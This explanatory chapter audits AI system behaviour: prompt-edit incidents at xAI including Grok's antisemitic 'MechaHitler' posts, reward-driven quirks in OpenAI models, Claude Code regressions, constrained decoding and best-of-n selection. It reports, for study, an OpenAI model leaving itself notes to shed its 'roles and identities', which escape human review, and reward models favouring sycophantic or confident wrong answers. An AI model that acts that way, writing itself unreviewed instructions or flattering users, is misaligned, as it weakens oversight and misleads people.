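A stranger case a year later shows how much aggregate tests can reveal. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company's models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. A single mention was harmless, and no single conversation would have given anyone a reason to investigate.

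OpenAI found the first clue when it split the counts by setting. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, that is about 78 times as many as in the rest of ChatGPT. The Nerdy system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explained part of the difference. OpenAI then compared training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal written to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers that mentioned the creatures higher.

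Goblins also appeared in conversations where nobody had chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked the words through training and found that they became more common without the Nerdy prompt at nearly the same relative rate as with it. The company concluded that the habit had spread. Its plausible explanation is that developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, so the model learns to imitate a tic that was rewarded earlier.

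This is better evidence than OpenAI offered for the flattery, because it identifies one signal and compares answers to the same tasks. It still isn't a direct test of the cause, which would require retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training by then and showed the habit too.

OpenAI therefore resorted to instructing Codex, its coding tool, to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant, according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI tells ChatGPT models to stop talking about goblins*. Users found the instruction before the company had explained it. Codex keeps its instructions in a file on the user's computer, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the lines about goblins. Anyone can therefore run the tool with and without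 those lines and compare the results, a test that nobody outside the company can run on the reward signal.

### The unauthorised edit of May 2025

Grok's first incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X, according to an xAI statement that VentureBeat reprinted. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes.

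xAI announced three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code and where anyone can see each change to a file. It would add checks so that employees could not alter a prompt without review. And a team would watch Grok's answers around the clock. The second measure was overdue: as The Decoder (2025) notes, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February.

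This fault was easier to investigate than the one in the GPT-4o update. Somebody typed a sentence at a known time, and a comparison with the previous version would show exactly what they had added. But xAI released only the time. It did not publish the text of the edit, name the person, or explain how the edit had passed the review. The public learned less about the cause than it had from OpenAI, even though OpenAI's fault was much harder to describe.

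### Finding the lines behind Grok's July posts

Grok's second incident began late on 7 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code that ran before the bot had put a set of old instructions back into Grok's input. Nobody had edited the prompt on purpose. For 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off, Grok posted antisemitic replies and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

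The old code had added eleven instructions, most of them harmless, such as to reply in the same language as the post. To find out which ones mattered, xAI ran ablations. An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes without it. The company blamed three lines:

- one telling Grok to speak bluntly, even if that offended the politically correct;
- one telling it to mirror the tone and language of the post it was answering;
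- one asking it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging".

A bot that reflects the tone of the post it replies to will write something hateful in a hateful thread. xAI concluded that the lines had made Grok put engagement and agreement with earlier posts ahead of its "core values".

xAI did not publish its procedure, but the method is standard. An investigator collects a fixed set of posts, including some that set off bad replies, and has the model answer each of them many times with the full prompt. She records the share of replies that are objectionable, *r*. Then she deletes one line, leaves the model, the sampling settings and every other line as they were, and repeats the whole run. The effect of line *i* is the difference between the two shares:

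effect(i) = r(full prompt) − r(full prompt without line i)

She puts the line back and moves on to the next. She needs many repetitions because the model samples its words. Suppose 20% of replies are objectionable with a line and 12% without it. With 50 replies in each run, the standard error of that gap of 8 percentage points is about 7 points, so the gap could easily be chance. With 1,000 replies, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, and the gap is almost certainly real.

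Deleting one line at a time can mislead an investigator when lines interact. If either of two instructions is enough to produce the bad replies, deleting one changes nothing, and the investigator wrongly clears both. With eleven lines, testing all 55 pairs is manageable, but testing every combination would take 2,048 versions of the prompt. xAI's conclusion is believable but hard for others to check, because xAI did not say whether its three lines were each harmful alone or only together, and it gave no rates or sample sizes.

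An ablation explains a tendency. It can show how much a line raised the share of hateful replies, which faithfully explains the bot's style during those 16 hours. For any single reply, the investigator can run the same post repeatedly with and without the line and report how much more likely such a reply became.

### Published prompts and the prompts in use

By July, xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts for nearly two months, and outsiders found a plausible cause of the change in tone there. PolitiFact reports that over the weekend before the incident, xAI told Grok in its public instructions to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can change an AI's behaviour quickly, without a full update.

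xAI blamed different lines, and at least one of them was missing from the public files. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for the sentence about offending the politically correct and found it nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI updated that collection by hand. A person who compared every published version would have seen the weekend's changes but not the sentence that xAI blamed. xAI's explanation was also the more comfortable one for the company, since it involved a technical accident and not a deliberate change. That is no evidence against it, but it is a reason to want the test results.

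The mismatch matters for any operator that versions its prompts, because software may add text to the reviewed prompt before sending it to the model. A decision trace therefore has to store the complete text as sent, or a fingerprint that identifies it, and not just the file's version number.

Publishing the prompt worked better a week later, when readers could see the problem, the remedy and the date in one place. When users asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and returned the "MechaHitler" meme, and when they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI adjusted the prompt and published the change on GitHub. Willison (2025) picked out the most relevant addition, which begins "Responses must stem from your independent analysis".

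When a prompt isn't published, people try to get the model to recite it, which is unreliable. A user of Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, reported that it refused. Willison first took the refusal for a deliberate restriction, then noted that it might be a display fault. When someone else got the model to output what appeared to be its prompt, he pointed out that it might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search.

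Few companies publish their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (July 2025) found no published system prompts for leading models at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and noted that one published prompt from another company left out the descriptions of the model's tools. The November edition lists DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as disclosing nothing. By then, xAI's published prompts covered Grok 4, the bot on X and text that xAI adds to developers' requests.

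In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI laboratory that publishes the prompts of its chat systems. Anthropic's archive starts in July 2024, and he converted it into a version history to compare the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 line by line. His description leaves out xAI, whose prompt collection was still public on its GitHub page in September 2026, though it may have been out of date. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an undated page on a third-party tracking site, lists the last change as six months old. If that is right, either Grok's prompts stayed the same for half a year or the published prompts no longer matched the ones in use.

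### An instruction to be brief, and other cases from 2026

Anthropic used ablation on a much milder problem in the spring of 2026. For weeks, users of Claude Code, its programming tool, had complained that the tool's work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the drop to three changes. On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep text between steps to 25 words or fewer, and final answers to 100 or fewer unless the task needed more. The changes began on different dates and affected different users, so their combined effect looked like a vague, general decline.

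The length limit shows that an instruction about style can affect content. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no harm. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April, four days after adding it. Removing lines in this way can only reveal damage that the tests measure, and the first set of tests had missed this drop. Anthropic now runs broad tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and has built tools that make such changes easier to review and audit.

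Users wanted to hear about the changes as they happened. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes one user who found it deceptive to change the prompt after publishing test results obtained with an older version. Another user reported that the brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. InfoQ treats this report as confirmed and says the improvement from the user's workaround supports Anthropic's diagnosis. But the workaround countered five supposed faults at once, so it cannot show that the length limit caused the problem.

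Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the model had shifted from researching first to editing first. From that many logs alone, an outsider can show that behaviour has changed and roughly when, but not whether the prompt, the settings or the model caused the change.

An AI system can write instructions for itself. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of what it called "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. The disclosures were part of a new procedure for reporting such problems more openly. news.at's *OpenAI machte weitere KI-Probleme öffentlich* (2026) reports that the cases included notes the software had occasionally left for itself. One recommended being free of the "roles and identities" that held other chatbots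 back, and treating the user as an equal. OpenAI said the model's behaviour did not change afterwards. Such a note can still work like a line in a system prompt, and a review of employees' edits would not catch it.

OpenAI has not explained every change of tone. In the summer of 2026, users complained that ChatGPT had begun to swear in ordinary conversations, for instance when saying how much sliced spring onion a recipe needed. Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026), a thin source, mentions several possible reasons. Free users had just moved to a new model, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI had revised its published rules for model behaviour, which tell models to avoid profanity by default but let context override this. Some users noticed the swearing only after they had sworn themselves. OpenAI could separate the effect of the new model from that of users' own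 swearing by sending the same polite messages to the old and new models from accounts with no history.

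## Fixing the format in advance: structured output

An instruction in a system prompt only makes a format more likely, whereas constrained decoding enforces it. The result, called structured output, is usually JSON, a plain-text notation that puts each value in a named field so that other programs can find the answer without interpreting prose.

### From a schema to a mask

The developer begins with a schema, which lists the fields and the values each may hold. The bank's schema has only the "fee applies" field, with its two values. Software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that produces every valid output and no invalid ones. As the model writes, a parser takes the grammar and the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next, according to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023). The software masks all other tokens by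 setting their probabilities to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. Sampling then continues as usual.

For a token *t* after the text *s*, the new probability is:

p_C(t | s) = p(t | s) · 1[t is allowed after s] / Z(s)

The term in square brackets equals 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. Z(s) is the total probability the model had given to the allowed tokens.

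For the customer whose charge ends next March, suppose the model gives the first word of the value a probability of 0.7 for "it", as in "it depends on the date", 0.2 for "true" and 0.1 for "false". Z is then 0.3, and masking raises "true" to 0.67 and "false" to 0.33. A log of Z would show that most of the probability lay on an answer the field cannot hold, but the finished output does not. Only whoever runs the model can keep that log, because masking requires the model's probabilities at every step. A bank that buys from a provider may be able to log only its schema and the output.

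Those two items are enough to verify the format. An auditor can run the output through a validator, a program that checks it against the schema and gives the same result every time. She doesn't need the model, the prompt or the sampling settings. But the guarantee holds only if the model finishes its answer. In tests by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (*Constrained Decoding*, 2026), the small model Qwen3.5-2B produced readable JSON for only 88.4% of maths questions even with a mask, probably because some answers reached the length limit before the closing bracket.

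### How masking changes the odds

The parser checks whether a token can still lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to produce one from there, so it can reverse the model's ranking of the valid outputs. Suppose a schema allows only two answers, "No charge" and "Charge applies". With invented probabilities, the model starts with "No" 90% of the time and "Charge" 10% of the time. After "No", it nearly always continues with a word the schema forbids, such as "unless", and continues with "charge" only 1% of the time. After "Charge", it continues with "applies" 90% of the time.

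| Valid output | Model's own probability | Share of all valid outputs | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A x: "No charge" | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 9.1% | 90% |
| B y: "Charge applies" | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 90.9% | 10% |

At the first step the mask removes nothing, since both words can begin a valid answer, so the software picks "No" nine times out of ten. At the second step "charge" is the only word left, and its probability rises from 0.01 to 1. The model's most likely answer was "No, unless...", but the customer reads "No charge". Lowering the temperature makes this error more frequent, and at 0 she would read "No charge" every time.

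In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) produced the effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral, an open-weight model, for a binary string ending in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepted only 00000 or any five-digit binary string starting with 1. Under this grammar, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. Whenever the first digit was 0, the grammar allowed only 00000, so the model could no longer follow the request.

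Their remedy, grammar-aligned decoding, aims to keep the model's own proportions among the valid outputs. For a complete output *w*, the target is:

Q(w) = P(w) · 1[w is valid] / Σ P(w′), summed over all valid outputs w′

To reach this target one token at a time, the software has to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would produce a valid output. In the bank example, this chance is 0.01 after "No" and 0.9 after "Charge", which gives weights of 0.009 and 0.09 and restores the right proportions. Ordinary masking in effect treats both chances as 1. For a real model, nobody can calculate the chance exactly because there are far too many possible continuations.

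Park and colleagues therefore estimate it from earlier samples. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removed along each path it has tried. If the first sample is "No charge", the algorithm records that only 1% of the probability after "No" is valid. It reduces the weight of "No" from 0.9 to 0.009, so the next sample has about a 92% chance of being "Charge applies". Once it has tried both paths, the proportions are exact.

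Real grammars have far more than two paths. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. ASAp would also complicate an audit, because each answer depends on the samples before it, so a replay would need the estimates as they stood at the time. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) proposes a lightweight correction, while *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask unchanged and trains the model under it, rewarding good complete answers.

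### Does a strict format make answers worse?

The dispute over reasoning began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared free text with JSON and two similar formats. Scores on reasoning tasks usually fell in the structured formats, and stricter formats tended to lower them more. GPT-4o mini solved 94.6% of grade-school maths problems in free text, 91.7% under an enforced schema and 87.0% in JSON mode, an older OpenAI setting. But the enforced schema did best on Last Letter, a puzzle where the model joins the last letters of four names, with 86.1% against 83.1% in free text. On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat free text, which Tam and colleagues attribute to the smaller choice of answers.

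Part of the damage came from the order of the fields. In the Last Letter task, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" before the "reason", so the model generated its answer before any reasoning. A grammar that puts the reasoning field first prevents this.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt found other faults. He writes for .txt, which develops structured-generation software and so has an interest in the outcome. The original prompts differed between free text and JSON, and one JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. The scoring method also affected the results. When Kurt rescored the same recorded free-text answers from Llama 3 8B, 35% were counted as correct with a strict text pattern, 57% with the AI model that Tam and colleagues had used to extract answers, and 61% with a more tolerant pattern.

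When Kurt ran that model on the maths problems with better prompts, it scored 77% without enforcement and 78% with it. On Last Letter, it scored about 66% with free text, 73% with a prompt that only asked for JSON, and 77% with the same prompt and the format enforced. These results are good evidence against a large loss of accuracy, at least for that model, but weak evidence that enforcement itself helps, because the rise from 73% to 77% on Last Letter amounts to six of 150 answers.

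In 2026 researchers tested on a larger scale the two steps that Kurt had separated on Last Letter: asking for a format in the prompt, and enforcing it with a mask. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, gave ten models the same prompts with and without a mask. For MATH-500, a set of competition problems, their results work out at the following percentages of correct answers:

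| Model | Format | Free text | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | JSON | 67.4 | 55.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | JSON | 84.4 | 77.6 | 71.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | JSON | 91.4 | 86.7 | 87.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | JSON | 78.3 | 80.4 | 83.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | JSON | 91.8 | 92.9 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | XML | 88.9 | 86.2 | 29.5 |

Asking for JSON in the prompt was enough to lower the accuracy of the first three models, which are open-weight. Grok and Claude lost no accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that the request causes most of the harm. Across the six open-weight models and all tasks and formats, the request lowered scores by 3.9 points on average and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. The mask had a larger effect on maths in JSON, where the request lowered the six models' scores by 6.6 points and the mask by a further 4.3.

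GPT-5.4 nano's performance collapsed in XML, another format with labelled fields, almost entirely because of the mask. The model stopped calculating and filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." All of these replies would pass a format check. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training on structured output had covered only JSON.

The format can also affect how well a model writes. When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to complete writing tasks in LaTeX, a typesetting language, its quality score fell 13.7 points from 51.5%. They then removed the markup, in case it had biased the AI judge, and the prose alone still scored 10.1 points lower.

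Nguyen and colleagues judge masking more favourably. With prompt and format held constant, masked answers matched or beat unmasked ones in nearly all their comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. With masking, for example, Gemma 2 9B's score on grade-school maths in JSON rose from 0% to 86.7%. Their results differ from Lee's largely because of the scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count any answer that breaks the format as wrong, even if it is correct JSON inside a code block, and only 0.2% of Gemma's unmasked answers met that standard. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer from malformed output. Strict scoring makes sense for a bank whose app fails on malformed JSON, and lenient scoring makes sense when a customer reads the reply herself.

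A schema can also add knowledge. On Last Letter, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% when it reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON, and using a mask to enforce only the JSON didn't change the score. When the schema also required exactly four letters, the score rose to 71.0%. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y but then wrote "aaday"; under the four-letter rule, the answer became "aady". Here the developer's rule decided part of the content, so a trace should include the schema version as well as the model's name.

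Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, for a given prompt and reasoning text, masking never lowers the probability of the correct answer if the schema permits that answer. This is compatible with the distortion in the bank example. If "Charge applies" is correct, masking raises its probability from 9% to 10%, but it also raises the probability of the wrong answer from 0.9% to 90%. The bank therefore usually sends the customer a wrong answer in a valid format, whereas without the mask about nine in ten outputs would have been invalid and the software could have tried again.

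Task difficulty may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) asked models to answer in JSON, with fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step. On 100 hard competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in free text and 88.7% in JSON, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 88.7% to 52.5%. When a prompt asked for the same details in prose, Haiku scored 80.7%. Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning when a model is close to its limits. But the two models scored almost the same in free text, so we can't tell from those scores which one had capacity to spare.

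Fan traces most of Haiku's loss to answers cut off at the length limit, which may explain why Lee and colleagues, using a simpler schema, saw no loss in the same model. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with enough room to finish, so length does not explain everything. Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from AIME, a harder contest. The drop is seven answers out of 133, too few to settle whether structured output makes the strongest models less accurate.

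### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

Lee and colleagues found that structured answers were usually shorter than free ones, by a median of 162 tokens, and that correct answers most often became wrong where the length changed most. A model that has to fit its reasoning into a field has less text to build on. The obvious remedy is to let it reason freely and apply the format afterwards.

The simplest version uses two calls. The model first answers in ordinary prose, and a second call converts that answer into the required format. Lee and colleagues compared one call and two calls with free text. With one call, Qwen3-8B lost an average of 5 points on graduate-level science, 8 on maths and 11 on logic puzzles. With two, it gained 7 points on science and 1 on logic, and lost 1 on maths. Across all six open-weight models, the second call significantly improved results in 42 of 72 combinations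 of model, task and format, and worsened them in two. It also roughly doubled the number of tokens and made users wait longer.

Letting the model write a chain of thought first gives a similar benefit with one call. This improved 43 of the 72 combinations but worsened 11, most of them logic puzzles, and it didn't help with writing. In Fan's version, which also uses one call, the model reasons first and then restates its solution in JSON. This raised Haiku's score from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% in free text.

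A method that needs less computation switches the mask on partway through. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, then applies the grammar. In the group's later tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens to an answer. Qwen3-8B, for example, used 188 tokens per maths problem instead of 176.

None of these methods works if the interface gives the model nowhere to write its reasoning. Fan tested GPT-4o mini, by then an old model, with forced function calling, which requires the model to reply with input for a program. The model usually wrote no reasoning and solved 10% of the problems, compared with 60% when it could answer in free text.

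With two calls, the second can also miscopy the answer from the first. The format check can't detect this, so the operator has to store the prose answer next to the formatted one. An auditor can then check whether "true" in the app matches the prose answer.

### The cost of the grammar engine

Grammar engines, the programs that build and apply the mask, take time to compile the schema into a grammar before the first token and to compute a new mask for every token. The bank can compile its fixed schema once and reuse the result. An assistant that loads different tools for each request may have to compile each time, which delays the first token.

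*XGrammar-2* (2026) reports that compilation took about 10 milliseconds with its own engine and more than 1,000 with its predecessor, XGrammar. The paper also measured a rival engine, llguidance, and found a delay per token of about 250 microseconds (millionths of a second) with one common response format and over 1,000 with another. *GRID* (2026) tested llguidance on part of the database language SQL. Compilation took 980 milliseconds. The median mask took 15 microseconds, but 10% of masks took 384 or more, and 1% took 1,200 or more.

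For an answer of 300 tokens, 15 microseconds per token would add less than 5 milliseconds, and 1,000 microseconds per token would add 0.3 seconds. Few users would notice either delay. Complex grammars can be much slower. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports averages for XGrammar as far apart as 26 and 649 milliseconds per token. At the higher figure, the same answer would take more than three minutes longer. The original *XGrammar* (2024) claimed "zero overhead" because the engine prepares masks while the graphics processor runs the model, but this only works if each mask is ready before the processor finishes.

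All these measurements come from developers comparing their own engine with competitors on grammars they chose themselves, so an operator would have to run timings on its own schemas. The trace should also include the engine's name and version, because engines can differ slightly in how they encode the same grammar. In the *GRID* tests, these differences caused every rival engine to reject at least one of 11 replayed outputs that *GRID* accepted.

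### Valid JSON that broke the contract

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned industrial shift logs into summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. The prototype gave the model the whole log in a single prompt and had it write the whole summary. Every output was valid JSON, but none met the data contract, the list of sections that the other systems relied on. Some required sections lacked their fields and others held empty lists, so a crew member reading the summary could not tell whether the shift had been quiet or records were missing.

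A stricter schema could have ruled out empty lists, since a grammar can require at least one entry, but the model would then have had to invent an event for any shift where nothing happened.

Microsoft's engineers instead went through the output fields in a spreadsheet and asked whether each value already existed in the log. More than half did, including times, severity levels and the operators' own descriptions. The new version has four stages:

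1. Ordinary software copies those values from the log, without using the model.
2. The model decides only what needs judgement, such as which section a record belongs in. Each decision carries the identifier of the log entry it concerns.
3. Software merges the two. If the model has supplied a different value for a copied field, the software keeps the original and logs the discrepancy.
4. The model links each conclusion in the finished summary to the log entries that support it.

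At first 47% of the summaries met the contract. The engineers compared the failures with their inputs and found that in every failed case the operator had logged no system conditions. They changed the software so that an empty section records what was examined and that nothing was found. Compliance rose to 73% and then to 100%, and stayed there when they switched to another model.

The test used only 15 synthetic logs, so 47% means seven summaries. The final 100% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because software now fills the sections that used to be empty. The design still lets an auditor check more than the original prompt did. She can automatically compare every copied severity level with the log, then trace each of the model's decisions to one entry and judge it herself. Microsoft does not report how often the model put a record in the right section, and it calls the fourth stage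 the least validated.

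## Choosing among several candidate answers

A format check accepts any answer in the correct format, regardless of quality, so some systems generate several answers and select one. Best-of-*n* selection generates *n* complete answers to the same request and returns the one scored highest by a reward model or by a second language model acting as a judge.

Each extra candidate adds less than the one before. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) measures an answer by the chance that the scorer would rank it above a fresh answer from the same model. On this scale, a single answer averages 0.5 and the best of *n* averages n / (n + 1), which is 0.8 for four candidates and 0.976 for 40. Going from 40 to 80 adds only 0.012. The formula holds even for a poor scorer, because it measures success by the scorer's own ranking.

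To replay the choice, an auditor needs the full text and scores of every candidate, the versions of the scorer and any prompt or rubric it used, the rule for breaking ties, and the weights if the selector combines several scores. Without the rejected candidates, the auditor could confirm the selected answer's score but not that it was the highest.

If a system stores its rejected candidates along with the selected answer, an auditor can use them to test the scorer. *BiasReducer* (2026) used several versions of a reward model to score the same fixed pool of candidates, so any difference in the selected answer could come only from the scoring. An auditor can compare last month's scorer with this month's in the same way.

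### A selector that replays exactly

*Decoupled Learning and Selection in Slate Recommendation for Privacy and Stability* (Urmian, Liu and Khalil, 2026) gives a detailed design for a selector whose choices can be replayed. It covers software that recommends a slate, a short ordered list of items such as practice questions for a student. A learner scores each item from past data, and a selector then chooses the slate by fixed rules. All the randomness is in the learner, so the selector always returns the same slate when given the same scores and other inputs.

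The selector chooses a slate of items using their learned scores and four operator settings, which Urmian and colleagues call levers. The levers shift the slate towards a target such as a level of difficulty, favour items with uncertain scores, penalise items that resemble those already chosen, and set the slate's length. The trace for each round contains the candidates' identities, the levers, the scores before and after adjustment, the uncertainties and similarities, the user's current state, the final slate and the tie-breaking rule. Anyone who runs the selector on this record gets the same slate and can see whether an item was chosen because of its learned score or because of a lever.

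The record stays fairly small because it holds only a few numbers per candidate and the similarities that the selector looked up. Choosing a slate of 10 items from 100 candidates involves at most about 1,000 similarities, whereas a full table of all pairs would have 10,000 entries. The selector computes these values anyway, so logging them adds storage and writing time but doesn't require ranking the candidates again.

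Urmian and colleagues also show how to tell from the log whether a slate would survive a change in the scores. At each step, the chosen item beats its closest rival by some margin. Call the smallest of these margins Γ, and suppose that a new version of the scorer changes each item's total by at most M. In the worst case the chosen item loses M and the rival gains M, so the gap shrinks by 2M. The slate therefore cannot change if

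M < Γ / 2

If the condition fails, the slate may or may not change. In tests on data from the Open University, 3,877 of 8,000 random disturbances met the condition, and none of those altered the slate. Urmian and colleagues acknowledge that this result verifies their software and adds nothing to the proof. The tests also show a limit of the rule, which gave no guarantee in more than half of the trials.

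An operator can make a ranking less sensitive to noise by blending the changing score with a stable one, called an anchor. The upper bound on the chance that noise changes the top of the ranking shrinks with exp(−γ² / (2(1 − w)²τ²)), where γ is the gap between the anchor's top items and the rest, w is the anchor's weight and τ is the size of the noise. Raising w from 0 to 0.75 multiplies the exponent by 16. Across data on courses, films and musical instruments, adding the anchor reduced the number of changed rankings by 53% to 81%. However, an outdated anchor also continues to influence the ranking.

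Urmian and colleagues studied recommendations and tested no generated text. The separation of scores from selection, the trace and the half-margin rule all carry over to generated answers, with a slate of one. But a rejected answer disappears unless someone stores its text, whereas a film stays in the catalogue under its own number. The half-margin rule also assumes that the candidates stay the same, so it can show that a new scorer would still have picked the same stored answer, but it can't cover the new answers that a fresh run would produce. Storing rejected answers also creates a privacy risk, because a bank's rejected answers, for example, may contain as much about a customer's mortgage as the one she received. A trace that contains raw user data exposes that data even if the learner protects it.

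### Why the bank sent answer B

Suppose the bank's assistant writes three answers for the customer whose early-repayment charge ends next March. A explains the charge and the date in one dense paragraph. B explains both in two plain sentences but leaves out an exception. C reproduces the relevant clause of the contract. The bank scores each answer for accuracy (weight 0.60), clarity (0.25) and tone (0.15). The scores in this example are invented.

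| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone | Total with weights 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | Total with weights 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.795 | 0.845 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.825 | 0.815 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.745 | 0.845 |

B wins. The record yields a contrastive explanation, which states why the system chose one answer and not another. The auditor multiplies each difference between B and A by its weight:

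B − A = 0.60 × (−0.10) + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.10 = −0.060 + 0.075 + 0.015 = 0.030

B's lead in clarity and tone was worth 0.09, which outweighed the 0.06 it lost on accuracy. Weights of 0.80 for accuracy, 0.15 for clarity and 0.05 for tone would have reversed the result, with A beating B by 0.845 to 0.815. If the weights for clarity and tone keep their original ratio, A wins when accuracy has more than about 69% of the total weight.

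With the second set of weights, though, A ties with C. C is 0.05 ahead of A on accuracy and 0.20 behind on both other criteria, so at an accuracy weight of 0.80 the two tie however the bank divides the remaining weight. If the bank breaks ties by choosing the earliest candidate, the customer gets A, and if it chooses the most accurate, she gets C. If the bank has no rule, a rounding difference in the computer's last digit could decide which answer she gets, and a replay on other software might select the other one.

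The explanation faithfully describes the selector's part in the decision, because these scores and weights produced the choice. It also shows that, under the bank's weights, the system sent the least accurate of the three answers. The person recorded in the audit trail as approving that policy should be able to defend it.

B leads by 0.03, so the half-margin rule guarantees its win only if every total changes by less than 0.015. A change of 0.025 in one accuracy score would reach that limit. If another scorer gave A 0.93 for accuracy and B 0.77, A would win by 0.813 to 0.807. The explanation is therefore only as reliable as the scores, which come from neural networks whose workings nobody can check by arithmetic.

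### What raises a score

Reward models have tended for years to favour long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school maths. For each question, the researchers paired a wrong answer first with a correct one of about 170 words, then with a correct one of about 480. An older model picked the correct answer far more often when that answer was long. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove this preference, had the opposite fault and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

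All five reward models also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure", and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained such a phrase. "I think it depends on the date" could therefore lose to a confident "No charge". When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred that answer in 24% to 63% of the cases they otherwise judged correctly. A selector that relies on such scores can favour flattering answers, as the reward signals did when OpenAI trained GPT-4o.

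Fein and colleagues reduced the reward model's biases about length and doubt by removing the direction matching each bias from the model's internal activity. Doing the same for agreement with users also made the model less likely to favour agreement when the user was right. In a test with 64 candidates per maths question, correcting for length almost eliminated the link between length and score among answers to the same question, but raised the accuracy of the selected answers only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

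Correcting one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a penalty on length during training made a model's answers shorter, but also more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. None of 30 published methods for correcting such biases came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking length, confidence and sycophancy together in the answers that a corrected scorer ranks highest, and an operator that stores its candidate answers already has the data to do this.

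Formatting is easy to check. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures it by counting paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text. An auditor could run the same counts on the answers a system chose and rejected over a month. If the chosen answers contained far more bold text, she could remove the bolding and score all the answers again to see whether the choices changed.

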